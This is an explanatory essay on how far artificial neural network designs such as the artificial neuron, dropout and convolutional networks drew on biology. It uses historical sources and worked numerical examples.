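# Do advances in artificial neural networks come from biology?

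## What is a neural network made of, and what did its founders take from the brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many small, nearly identical calculating units. Engineers feed it examples and adjust its internal numbers until the outputs are right, instead of writing rules for its behaviour. These programs recognise faces, translate languages and write text, and they account for most of what people now call artificial intelligence. The units are named after neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, and over the past eighty years researchers have said that the brain inspired many other parts of these programs too. Judging those claims requires a rough understanding of how both kinds of neuron work.

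### The neuron and its artificial counterpart

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons through its dendrites, thin branches that spread out from the cell body. The signals arrive at junctions called synapses, and some push the neuron towards firing while others hold it back. Oakland University's *The Biological Neuron*, a teaching page, describes the cell body as adding up these signals. If the total is large enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to its synapses with other neurons.

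The artificial neuron keeps that outline and replaces its contents with arithmetic:

output = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. To compute w·x, the unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The bias, b, is a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on, and the activation function, f, turns the total into the output. A common f leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero.

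Suppose the three inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias is −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. Adding the bias gives 0.5, which is positive, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the third input drops to zero, the total becomes −0.1, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0. The weights represent synapses, the negative ones represent inhibitory synapses, and the bias represents the threshold.

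A layer is a group of such units working in parallel, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Stacking layers matters because a single unit cannot do some simple tasks. For example, no choice of two weights and a bias makes one unit turn on only when exactly one of two on–off inputs is on, but three units in two layers can do this.

### How training sets the weights

The weights of a modern network are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to lower or raise a quantity called the objective. A common objective is the squared error. If the right answer in the example above was 1.0, the output of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25.

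Gradient descent calculates how fast the error changes as each weight increases, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Here these slopes are −1.0, −0.5 and −2.0 for the three weights and −1.0 for the bias. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.65, −0.375 and 0.4 and the bias becomes −0.45. The same inputs now give an output of about 0.81, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.035. The third weight changed most because its input was the largest. Real training repeats this step over many examples.

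With several layers, the slopes are harder to find because a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation finds them by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards. It starts with the error at the output and calculates each unit's contribution to that error from the contributions of the units it feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), networks corrected errors only in their final layer until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 what backpropagation could do.

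### Architecture and training method

The architecture of a network is its fixed layout, meaning what units it has, how they connect and what operations they perform. It includes the number of layers and the choice of f. The training method is everything that sets the weights, including the data, the objective, the learning rule (such as gradient descent) and the schedule of step sizes. If two engineers train copies of the same architecture, one on photographs of animals and the other on X-rays, the resulting programs will have the same layout but different weights.

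Some techniques are hard to class as either architecture or training method. In dropout, the training program switches off a random selection of units at each step, which discourages solutions that depend on any one of them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, traces the idea to the occasional misfiring of real neurons. Dropout changes which units take part, as a change of architecture would, but it makes more sense to class it as a training method because all the units return when training ends and only the weights stay changed.

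### Neurons as logic

The formula for the artificial neuron comes from work that involved no training. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a neuron fires completely or not at all, and that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and that the wiring never changes.

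Those assumptions turn neurons into logic gates. A cell with two inputs computes AND if it needs both to fire and OR if it needs only one, and an inhibitory synapse supplies NOT. McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas can describe the behaviour of any net without loops, and that a net can be built to carry out any formula of a broad class. They applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their net, the "warm" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the previous two steps.

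McCulloch and Pitts took from physiology the all-or-none spike, the threshold, inhibition and the synaptic delay, which they put at more than half a millisecond. The rest is logic, and the three entries in their reference list are all logic books. The logic also seems to have come first. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces McCulloch's search, from 1923, for a "psychon", a smallest mental event that either happens or does not. McCulloch realized only around 1929 that neural impulses fitted the description. This chronology relies on his recollections from the 1960s. He also knew real brains from the laboratory, having worked at Yale from 1934 with Johannes Dusser de Barenne, a physiologist who studied the cortex of living animals by applying strychnine to it.

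McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model simplified real neurons. They knew that a neuron's threshold changes with the cell's chemistry and that learning leaves permanent changes, and they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They argued that these details did not affect the logic. To show this for learning, they imagined a synapse that starts out ineffective and begins to work once its signal arrives while the receiving neuron is firing. They then proved that a net with fixed synapses and loops could replace it. They introduced this learning rule, which is very close to the one that made Donald Hebb famous six years later, only to show that they could do without it.

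Computer designers were among the first to use the paper. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a report on the design of EDVAC, a planned electronic computer, which became the founding text of computer architecture. The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley confirm in Communications of the ACM that the report's only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts. Von Neumann adapted their notation for neurons to draw the machine's circuits, and he called its components "organs" and its storage "memory". In an essay in The Transmitter, Zador describes the citation as an early exchange of ideas between neuroscience and computing, and adds that a whole chapter of the report discusses whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like.

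The citation is weak evidence that computers owe their design to the brain. Claude Shannon had already shown that digital circuits and propositional logic are equivalent, and von Neumann used the neurons as a convenient way to draw switches. In lectures from the same year, he used them to lay out a binary adder and a counter. Haigh and Priestley also point out that later neural networks in AI had nearly the opposite purpose, because their builders wanted to move away from propositional logic.

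### Neurons that learn

Hebb was a Canadian psychologist who wanted to explain how thought could arise from nerve cells. He thought the mathematical models of the day had simplified the psychological problem "almost out of existence". In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. Hebb stated this rule in words, but later researchers usually write it as a formula, in which the change in a weight equals a small constant times the activity of the sending unit times the activity of the receiving unit. He expected cells that a stimulus often excites together to link up into a "cell-assembly", whose activity could outlast the stimulus.

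Hebb gave neural networks a conjecture about synapses, and much of the support for it came from the behaviour of animals. He knew the anatomy well. He relied on Rafael Lorente de Nó's studies of the knobs that axons form where they touch other cells, and on experiments by McCulloch and others in which excitation at one spot of the visual cortex spread widely over the neighbouring area. But he had no observation of a synapse growing stronger with use. He admitted that there was "certainly no direct evidence" for his favoured mechanism, growth of the knobs, and he called the general idea of association "an old one". Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, finds a first version of the conjecture in Hebb's master's thesis, which drew on Charles Sherrington's experiments on reflexes and Ivan Pavlov's on conditioning. In that version an excited neuron also sends less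 to inactive neurons, a weakening that the 1949 postulate leaves out.

Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, combined threshold units with learning. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he complained that the logical models needed exact wiring, which brains do not seem to have. He assumed that an infant's nervous system starts out largely random and organises itself through experience, a position he credited to Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek and two other theorists. Since nobody can write a logical formula for unknown wiring, he turned to probability theory.

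Rosenblatt's machine had a "retina" of on–off points with random connections to a set of association units. Each association unit fired if its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reached a threshold. These units fed a few response units, and the response with the strongest input suppressed its rivals. Learning changed an association unit's "value", the strength of the impulses it sent out. In one of three versions he analysed, active units gained value at the expense of inactive ones, so the total stayed constant. The same stimulus would then tend to bring back the same response. His equations gave the probability that a unit would respond to a given stimulus, and the probability that it would also respond to a second one.

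Rosenblatt considered two rules for the feedback from response units. He judged one more plausible anatomically but used the other for most of his systems because it was easier to analyse. The usual account of the perceptron's legacy, which Zador repeats, is that it made synaptic connections the main site of learning. This doesn't quite match the 1958 paper, in which the adjustable value belonged to the whole unit and Rosenblatt guessed that it depended on the cell's metabolism. The modern formula gives each connection its own weight, which is closer to Hebb. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), a review for engineers, points out that later writers have described Rosenblatt's network as a single neuron, although it had 1,000 neurons.

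### What the artificial neuron leaves out

A real neuron emits a train of spikes, while an artificial one emits a single number, which can be read at best as an average firing rate that omits the timing of each spike. McCulloch and Pitts did include time in their model, measured in synaptic delays, and their cold-object illusion depends on it. A standard layered network has no time steps. It also uses more or less the same formula throughout, whereas Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) stresses the brain's "astounding cellular diversity."

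The dendrites may be the largest omission. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a synapse's position on the cell makes no difference. But Hebb, following Lorente de Nó, explained in a footnote that two inputs reinforce each other because their contacts lie close together. Researchers have since found that dendrites produce local spikes with their own thresholds and can act as AND gates. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* recounts how this led Bartlett Mel and Yiota Poirazi to picture one neuron as a two-layer network, with the dendrites as the first layer and the cell body as the second.

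Researchers later compared artificial and biological neurons by training artificial networks to reproduce the input-output behavior of one simulated cortical neuron. They added layers until the match reached 99% at the scale of milliseconds. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that this took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 artificial neurons. These figures measure how hard a neuron is to imitate, but much of its detail could be a by-product of running a living cell and irrelevant to intelligence. Networks built from much simpler artificial neurons have done very well without it.

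Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, accepts that artificial and biological neurons are only superficially alike, but still credits neuroscience with an "enormous impact" on machine learning, because whole systems can resemble each other in how they represent and process information. Judging whether neuroscience deserves this credit requires examining convolution, attention, reinforcement learning and the other additions since Rosenblatt separately, to establish where each idea came from, how closely it matches what brains do, and whether the biological element is what makes it work. The answers also bear on a practical dispute over whether engineers who look to biology should expect more help with training methods than with architecture.

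## How can one tell afterwards whether biology inspired a design?

One has to judge separately whether a design came from biology, whether it resembles biology, and how much its biological element contributes. An engineer can misremember an idea from a textbook on the brain and build something useful that no brain contains. Engineers can also derive a method from algebra that neuroscientists later find in the cortex.

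The usual labels for a design's history combine a verdict on origin with one on resemblance.

| Label | Where the idea came from | Resemblance | What would overturn the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct borrowing | A specific biological finding that the designers knew | Close, at least in the borrowed part | Proof that the finding came later or that the designers had not heard of it |
| Loose inspiration | A general idea from biology, with working details from elsewhere | Often slight | Signs that the idea made no difference to what the designers did |
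| Convergence | Engineering, independently of the biology | Close | Signs that the designers knew the biology |
| Later attribution | Some other source, with the biology added afterwards | Close or slight | An early document in which the designers mention the biology |
| Engineering origin | Mathematics, hardware limits or trial and error | Usually slight | The same |

The table has no column for contribution because contribution does not depend on a design's history. A design borrowed directly from biology can turn out to be useless, and one with a purely mathematical origin can work for the same reason as its counterpart in the brain.

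One should also record which science supplied the idea. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, along with every other field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces. On that definition, an experiment on how rats learn to press a lever is neuroscience even if nobody examined the rats' brains. This makes neuroscience look more influential than it would to a laboratory deciding whether to hire people who record from neurons. Evolutionary biology needs its own entry, because some ideas come from theories about how populations change and have nothing to do with brains.

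An informal list that circulates online gives four explanations for the likeness between AI techniques and biology. Engineers and evolution may converge because a problem has only one good answer. Researchers may copy biology because evolution has already solved the problem. They may like machines that resemble people. Or the likeness may be marketing, a thin similarity that attracts attention. Someone replied that the last explanation assumes bad faith, and widened it to cover every case where the technique and the biology are not really alike. Biology may have come up while people were looking for ideas, or someone may have copied a mistaken picture of the brain. The amended version is better because people can sincerely credit biology for an idea and still build something unlike it. The list's author also suggested that if copying is the main explanation, the pace of neuroscience may limit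 the pace of AI.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

It makes sense to start with the paper that introduced the design, because its authors wrote it around the time they did the work. But they wrote it to persuade other researchers, and they may have included a citation for decoration or convenience. Von Neumann cited McCulloch and Pitts mainly because their neurons were a convenient way to draw switches. Authors also leave out where an idea came from when space is short or the story seems undignified, so a paper's failure to mention biology is weak evidence that biology played no part. Drafts and letters can supply what the paper omits, but few become public, and some were written long afterwards, such as the email in which Dzmitry Bahdanau explained how he came up with attention, a component of today's language models.

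Recollections can reveal motives that nobody wrote down at the time, but they come from people who know how the work turned out and have often told the story before. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of dropout, described another bias in a Reddit question-and-answer session reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016). He wrote that if the collaborators on a paper each honestly estimate their share of the credit, the shares usually add up to a lot more than 1, because people notice their own work more than other people's. Whole fields may well overestimate their own contributions in the same way.

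Dates are harder to dispute, but they mostly help rule out borrowing. If a biological finding appeared after a design, the designers could not have borrowed it unless they heard about it early. If it appeared before, they could have used it, but the date doesn't show that they did.

A similarity between a design and biology is better evidence of copying when the shared detail is arbitrary. Two systems that do the same job may share useful features because the job requires them, just as students who solve a problem correctly get the same answer. Teachers detect copied homework by its shared mistakes, and the equivalent here would be a shared quirk with no obvious use. Engineers tend to remove such quirks, though, so this evidence is rare.

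Ablation removes or replaces one component of a network and measures the change in performance. This can show how much the component contributes, but not where the idea for it came from. The result is also easy to misread, because a network may need a component without needing its biological features. Testing whether those features matter requires comparing the component with a non-biological replacement that does the same job.

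Even if biology inspired a design, the idea might have come without it. Similar methods developed by people with no interest in biology suggest that it would have, but nobody can rerun history to check. An idea that was bound to appear may still have appeared years sooner because somebody was thinking about brains.

### How dropout works

Dropout is a good test case because Hinton has given several accounts of its origin and other writers have added more. It is a method for reducing overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They used "co-adaptation" to mean that a unit becomes useful only in combination with several other specific units, and that combination may work only on the training examples.

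For each training example, the program keeps each unit with probability p and otherwise removes it, along with its connections. It calculates the output from the remaining units and adjusts only their weights. For the next example it makes a new random selection. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) report in *Dropout* that a p of 0.5 suits the hidden units, those between input and output, in a wide range of networks. A higher value, often 0.8, works better for the inputs.

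Suppose four hidden units have outputs of 2, 1, 3 and 1 and feed a single output unit through weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. The output unit has no bias or activation function. The hidden units contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, for a total of 2.0. Suppose also that the right answer is 1.0 and the program happens to keep only the units that contribute 1.0 and 0.6. The output is then 1.6 and the squared error is 0.36. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent lowers the weight of 0.5 to 0.476 and the weight of 0.2 to 0.164, and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

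When training ends, all the units return and the program multiplies their outgoing weights by p. Without this correction, the output unit would receive about twice as much input as it did on average during training. Halving the original weights in the example gives an output of 1.0, exactly the average over the 16 possible selections from the four units. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these "thinned" networks, which all share one set of weights. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as a way to train this whole collection and average its predictions with little computation, although the average is only approximate in a network with several layers.

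A little algebra shows why this discourages co-adaptation. Let y be the right answer and c the contribution of each hidden unit. Averaged over all the random selections, the squared error is

average error = (y − pΣc)² + p(1 − p)Σc²

where Σc is the sum of the contributions and Σc² the sum of their squares. The part before the plus sign is the squared error of the full network with its reduced weights. The part after it is a penalty on large contributions, which in the example comes to 0.25 × (1.0 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16) = 0.54. Now suppose that one unit contributes 5, another −3, and the other two nothing. The total is still 2.0, so the full network gives the same answer as before, but the penalty is 8.5. One unit overshoots and the other corrects it, and the arrangement fails whenever only one of them is present.

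### Where dropout came from

In 2012, Hinton and colleagues presented dropout as a way to prevent co-adaptation and then as an efficient way to average many models. They then compared it with bagging, which involves training separate models on different random samples of the data, and with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. They mentioned biology only in the closing paragraph, where they noted "an intriguing similarity" to a recent theory of the role of sex in evolution. Two years later, Srivastava and colleagues put the same theory at the start of a section called "Motivation".

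In 2008 the biologist Adi Livnat, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and others published a theory of why sex is so common. Asexual reproduction passes on a set of well-matched genes almost intact, while sex breaks the set up, which seems a poor way to produce fit offspring. According to the theory, sex favours "mixable" genes, which work well with many different other genes, over genes that excel in one combination. Srivastava and colleagues compare these genes to the hidden units in a network trained with dropout, each of which has to work with a random sample of the others. They also draw an analogy with conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each will probably cause more havoc than one plot that requires fifty people to play their parts correctly.

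Hinton gave a longer history on Reddit in August 2016, and the Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼* (2016) reproduces it in full. In about 2004 the statistician Radford Neal suggested to him that brains might be big because they learn an ensemble, a large set of models whose predictions are combined. Hinton thought this would waste hardware, since each model would have to discover the same features. Then he realised that a "model" could be whichever neurons were active. Soon afterwards he asked a teller at his bank why the staff kept changing. The teller didn't know, and Hinton guessed that fraud would require employees to cooperate and that moving them around made this harder. Similarly, removing different neurons at random for each example would make it harder for neurons to rely on one another. He tried this "rather sloppily", found it no better than keeping the squared weights small, and forgot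 about it. In 2011 he heard, or thought he heard, Papadimitriou say that sex exists purely to split up complicated co-adaptations. He went back to the idea with his students, and this time it worked.

If these dates are right, the theory about sex cannot be the source of the procedure, because Hinton tried the procedure about four years before the theory appeared. The theory was the reason he returned to it. The papers support his account in small ways: the 2012 paper includes thanks to Neal for discussions, and the mention of conspiracies in the 2014 paper recalls his story about the bank. But Hinton was an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence. Livnat's laboratory at the University of Haifa accurately describes the theory as "a motivational source" for dropout, and Vasylenko et al. (2020) use similar words.

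People who write about neuroscience and AI usually trace dropout to noise in the brain instead. Hassabis and colleagues write that the randomness of neural firing motivated dropout, and they cite the 2012 paper, which doesn't mention that motive. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) likewise credits the "intrinsic stochasticity of neural dynamics". The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* links dropout to synaptic failure, in which a spike reaches a synapse but no signal crosses it. Zador links it to the misfiring of whole neurons. The 2012 paper's omission of noise is some evidence against these accounts, because its appendix does link other parts of the networks to biology, specifically to complex cells in the visual cortex and to lateral inhibition, by which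 active neurons suppress their neighbours.

Hinton also told the noise story himself. In his earlier Reddit session, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates to November 2014, he reasoned that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, so brains must learn with far more parameters than data. He wrote that one motivation for dropout was the idea that very noisy spikes could protect the brain against overfitting in this situation. Noise has a smaller role in his 2016 answer, where he first had the idea of random subsets and then thought it "might explain" the noise.

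### Judging dropout

Dropout is best described as loosely inspired by biology, mainly by evolutionary theory, the influence with the best evidence. A recollection and an acknowledgement support the influence of Neal's conjecture about the brain, while only a recollection supports that of noisy spikes. Synaptic failure looks like a later attribution, since Hinton mentions it in neither of his accounts. The bank story involved no biology. None of this amounts to direct borrowing, because even Neal's remark was a guess about why brains are large, not an experimental finding. This seems typical of how Hinton used ideas about the brain. He recalled in Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton* that the physiology course at Cambridge covered only how neurons conduct impulses, which he found "extremely disappointing" as an account of how the brain works.

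Dropout bears only a slight resemblance to either noisy neurons or sexual reproduction. A failing synapse silences one connection, while dropout removes a unit with all its connections. The noise in a neuron's spikes depends on how fast it is firing, but dropout removes busy and quiet hidden units with the same probability. Brains also stay noisy throughout life, whereas dropout is used only during training. Sexual reproduction looks closer because an offspring gets half of each parent's genes and dropout usually keeps half the hidden units, but Hinton and colleagues settled on a half after trying other probabilities and finding that extreme ones tended to do worse. In reproduction, genes from the other parent also replace those left out, and the offspring then compete to survive, whereas dropout does not replace missing units or make the thinned networks compete. Hinton claimed only that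 dropout and sexual reproduction share "the same abstract idea".

Random omission, or dropout, certainly improved the networks of its day. Hinton and colleagues tested it on a network that Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had described in 2006 and already partly trained on handwritten digits. The network made 118 errors on 10,000 test images when they finished its training in the ordinary way, and 92 when they used dropout. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, dropout in one layer cut a network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit a little, because they had chosen the layout that performed best with dropout. Their best-known result, a fall from 160 errors on the digits to about 130, is harder to interpret because they also put a new limit on the size of the weights.

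These experiments show that omission helps, but not whether its likeness to biology matters. In the worked example, dropout's only effect is to add the penalty p(1 − p)Σc². According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), dropout in any linear regression is equivalent to a standard penalty on squared weights, with a different strength for each input. An engineer could add that penalty directly without omitting anything. This may be part of why Hinton's attempt in 2004 did no better than keeping the squared weights small. Dropout has no such simple equivalent in deep networks, so random omission is still useful there, but the reasons people give for its success are statistical.

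*Continuous Dropout* (2019) comes closer to testing whether biology contributed to a design. It says that nobody had yet explained dropout in terms of the brain, draws an analogy with the firing patterns of human neurons, and replaces dropout's on–off choice with continuous random values. The new version gave better test results, so an analogy noticed after dropout was invented had helped shape a new design. However, the paper's mathematical analysis shows that the method is equivalent to a penalty on the covariance between weights, inputs and hidden units. The gain may therefore come from a better penalty rather than from any resemblance to the brain.

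Dropout would probably have come without biology, though perhaps later. Srivastava and colleagues cite several related methods. Denoising autoencoders, from 2008, learn to restore inputs that the training program has corrupted, and methods from 2006 and 2010 assume an adversary that chooses which inputs to delete. Extending such changes from inputs to hidden units was a modest step. Yet Hinton had already taken that step and then left the idea alone for about seven years, until he heard a talk about sexual reproduction.

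### Does "loose inspiration" mean anything?

Almost any design might count as biologically inspired if loose inspiration is enough. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman makes this complaint as part of a broader case against the usual history. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) notes that AI researchers usually say they want computational principles from biology rather than details of anatomy or chemistry. But nobody can read principles directly from recordings of neurons. A researcher has to know what kind of structure to look for, and running the recordings through a statistical algorithm only postpones the problem, because someone must interpret the output. The theories that guide the search have often come from outside biology. Neuroscientists have used information theory to model how neurons code signals efficiently, and statistical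 decision theory to model how the brain gathers evidence before a choice.

Gershman agrees that inspiration is always loose, since nobody can transfer every detail of a brain, but he thinks this threatens to empty the word of meaning. A meaningful claim of inspiration would have to specify which details to transfer, and choosing them requires already having a computational theory. He also argues that convolutional networks contradicted the recordings that inspired them and that studies of animals shaped reinforcement learning only weakly. He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

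Much of the record fits the point that a researcher needs a theory first. McCulloch had his idea of a psychon before he saw that nerve impulses would serve as one. Neal's suggestion about the brain depended on ensembles, a statistical idea. Even the biology in Papadimitriou's talk was a theory that a computer scientist had helped develop. But a fact about the brain can still determine which theory a researcher takes up, or pose a puzzle that an existing theory then solves, as the mismatch between the number of synapses in a brain and the number of seconds in a lifetime did for Hinton.

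A claim of loose inspiration is not empty if one can name the idea, the person who met it, and what that person did differently as a result. Papadimitriou's talk meets this standard because it led Hinton to resume an abandoned experiment, but synaptic failure does not. Selection bias is a more serious problem. In Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, Gershman and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield discussed the value of neuroscience for AI, and the conversation included a comparison of general principles to seeds, not all of which will scale. A fair estimate of biology's value would therefore count the ideas that failed to scale, which histories of successful designs leave out. Gershman's list of theories from outside biology has a similar flaw, since he gives striking examples rather than a count.

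Gershman prefers convergence to inspiration as a guide. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, he takes this as a clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least if the goal is human-like intelligence. He considers convergence neither necessary nor sufficient, and recommends it mainly for choosing between algorithms that existing tests fail to separate. Hassabis and colleagues had already proposed much the same idea, which they called validation, but they wanted to use it alongside inspiration rather than instead of it.

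Gershman's own argument about theory gives a reason to put less weight on convergence between neuroscience and engineering. If neuroscientists see what their theories prepare them to see, and those theories come from engineering, they will tend to find engineers' algorithms in the brain. Gershman's example is the apparent randomness of neural activity, which researchers have explained as a way to escape poor solutions, sample from probabilities, explore or prevent overfitting. He notes that these explanations typically start from engineering ideas.

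The reasoning can be circular, as with dropout. In a talk abstract included in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), Hinton used recent results in machine learning, including dropout, to explain why neurons in the cortex send randomly timed spikes and why sex evolved. Three years later, the Stanford HAI essay gave neural randomness as the inspiration for dropout. A reader of both might count one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. Convergence is more persuasive when neuroscientists measured the mechanism and engineers built the algorithm without knowing of each other's work. Even then, it can only be used to evaluate an existing algorithm, and people who study the brain for ideas are usually hoping for a new one.

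## Did convolutional networks come from the visual cortex?

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. These networks dominated computer vision in the 2010s, before transformers began to replace them, and are probably the most popular example of AI borrowing from the brain. In Kuzovkin's summary of the usual story, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the animal visual cortex led to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron and then to Yann LeCun's networks. The record supports this story well up to the neocognitron. After that, the link with the cortex is looser, and the feature that did most to make these networks practical did not come from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings.

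### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

The receptive field of a visual neuron is the part of the scene where light can change how the neuron fires. Hubel and Wiesel began by showing cats small light and dark spots, as the physiologist Stephen Kuffler had done, but cells in the visual cortex did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had been recording from one cell for several hours in 1958 when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the slide, not the dot. The edge had cast a faint moving line on the retina, at an angle that made the cell fire.

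In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of white light onto a screen in front of them. One of the two types of cell they described, the simple cell, has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it, often a narrow strip with a flank on each side. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* adds two criteria, that the effects of light roughly add up and that they cancel out under even lighting. Combining the effects in this way is close to the weighted sum in an artificial neuron. With weights of −1, 2 and −1 for the left flank, the strip and the right flank, a bright bar on the strip gives a total of 2, and even lighting gives 0.

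A complex cell also responds best to edges or bars at a particular angle, but does so over a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the wiring might produce both types of cell. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, have small round receptive fields. As *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* explains, they proposed that a simple cell receives signals from several relay cells whose fields lie in a row, which would make it respond best to a bar along that row. A complex cell would then combine signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions. Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from the cells' responses, without tracing the connections.

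### How Fukushima turned cell types into layers

Fukushima was an electrical engineer at NHK, the Japanese broadcaster. He told Asian Scientist (*The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, 2021) that machine learning had not interested him at first and he wanted to know how animals' brains process information. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated a familiar pattern in a new position as a different pattern. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he set out to fix this with a structure "suggested by that of the visual nervous system of the vertebrate".

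The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which stand for simple cells, with layers of C-cells, which stand for complex cells. Each layer contains 24 "planes". A plane is a grid of cells that all detect the same feature, each at a different position. An S-cell in the first layer receives input from a patch of 5 by 5 points in the image, and it outputs zero unless its excitation outweighs its inhibition. A C-cell receives input from a patch of S-cells in a single plane and adds up their outputs, with a ceiling on the result. If x is the C-cell's net input after inhibition, its output in Fukushima's simulation is

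output = x / (0.5 + x)

for positive x. An x of 1 gives 0.67, and doubling it to 2 gives only 0.8. One strongly active S-cell is therefore enough for a large response, and if the feature moves a little, a neighbouring S-cell takes over and the C-cell keeps responding. Fukushima (2013) later described this as blurring.

The network has three such pairs of layers. When the image contains an "A", some first-stage cells respond to the peak at the top and others to the places where the crossbar meets the sides. Second-stage cells respond to these features in roughly the right arrangement. In the last stage, one C-cell responds to the whole letter wherever it appears.

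Fukushima knew he was going beyond the evidence. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because some fibres from the relay run directly to complex cells, but he kept it as a sketch of the main flow of information. Hubel and Wiesel had described only the lower levels, so he assumed that the same alternation continued further up. He cited reports of cells in monkeys that respond to triangles or to the silhouette of a monkey's hand.

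The network learned without labels. After each image, the program compared S-cells across all the planes, found the most active one in each small neighbourhood, and chose at most one winner per plane. It strengthened each winner's connections to active inputs, much as Hebb had proposed. Then it made the same changes to every other cell in that plane, so they all continued to detect the same feature.

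Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses change together as they do in the neocognitron. As evidence that they might, he cited experiments on fish and amphibians in which surgeons removed half of the optic tectum, a visual centre of the brain. The fibres from the eye regrew and formed an orderly, compressed map of the whole retina on the remaining half. He told *Asian Scientist* that this had inspired him to introduce a "seed cell" whose connections the other cells share. But the experiments show only that something coordinates connections across a whole sheet of cells. The neocognitron relies on the much stronger assumption that the cells in a plane have identical connection strengths.

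Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, at random positions on a grid of 16 by 16 points. Each digit came to activate its own cell in the last layer, and shifts and small distortions did not change the response. The network could learn all ten digits only if he tuned its settings carefully and presented the digits skilfully. He suspected that 24 planes were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more.

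### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

The xcorr blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) identifies the S-layer's operation as a convolution. In a network, a convolution computes the same weighted sum at every position of the input. The weights are called the kernel, and the grid of results is called a feature map, the modern name for one of Fukushima's planes.

Take a row of eight pixels in which only the fourth is bright:

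0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0

Sliding the kernel (−1, 2, −1) along the row gives six totals, one for each group of three neighbouring pixels. After the activation function replaces negative totals with zero, the feature map is

0 0 2 0 0 0

If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the 2 in the feature map does too, so convolution preserves information about where a feature is. Pooling discards some of this information by replacing each group of neighbouring values with a single number. Max pooling takes the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. With max pooling in pairs, the six values become 0 2 0, and this result stays the same when the bright pixel moves one place. If it moves one place further, the result becomes 0 0 2. Because pooling can cancel out only small shifts, Fukushima repeated the step at each stage.

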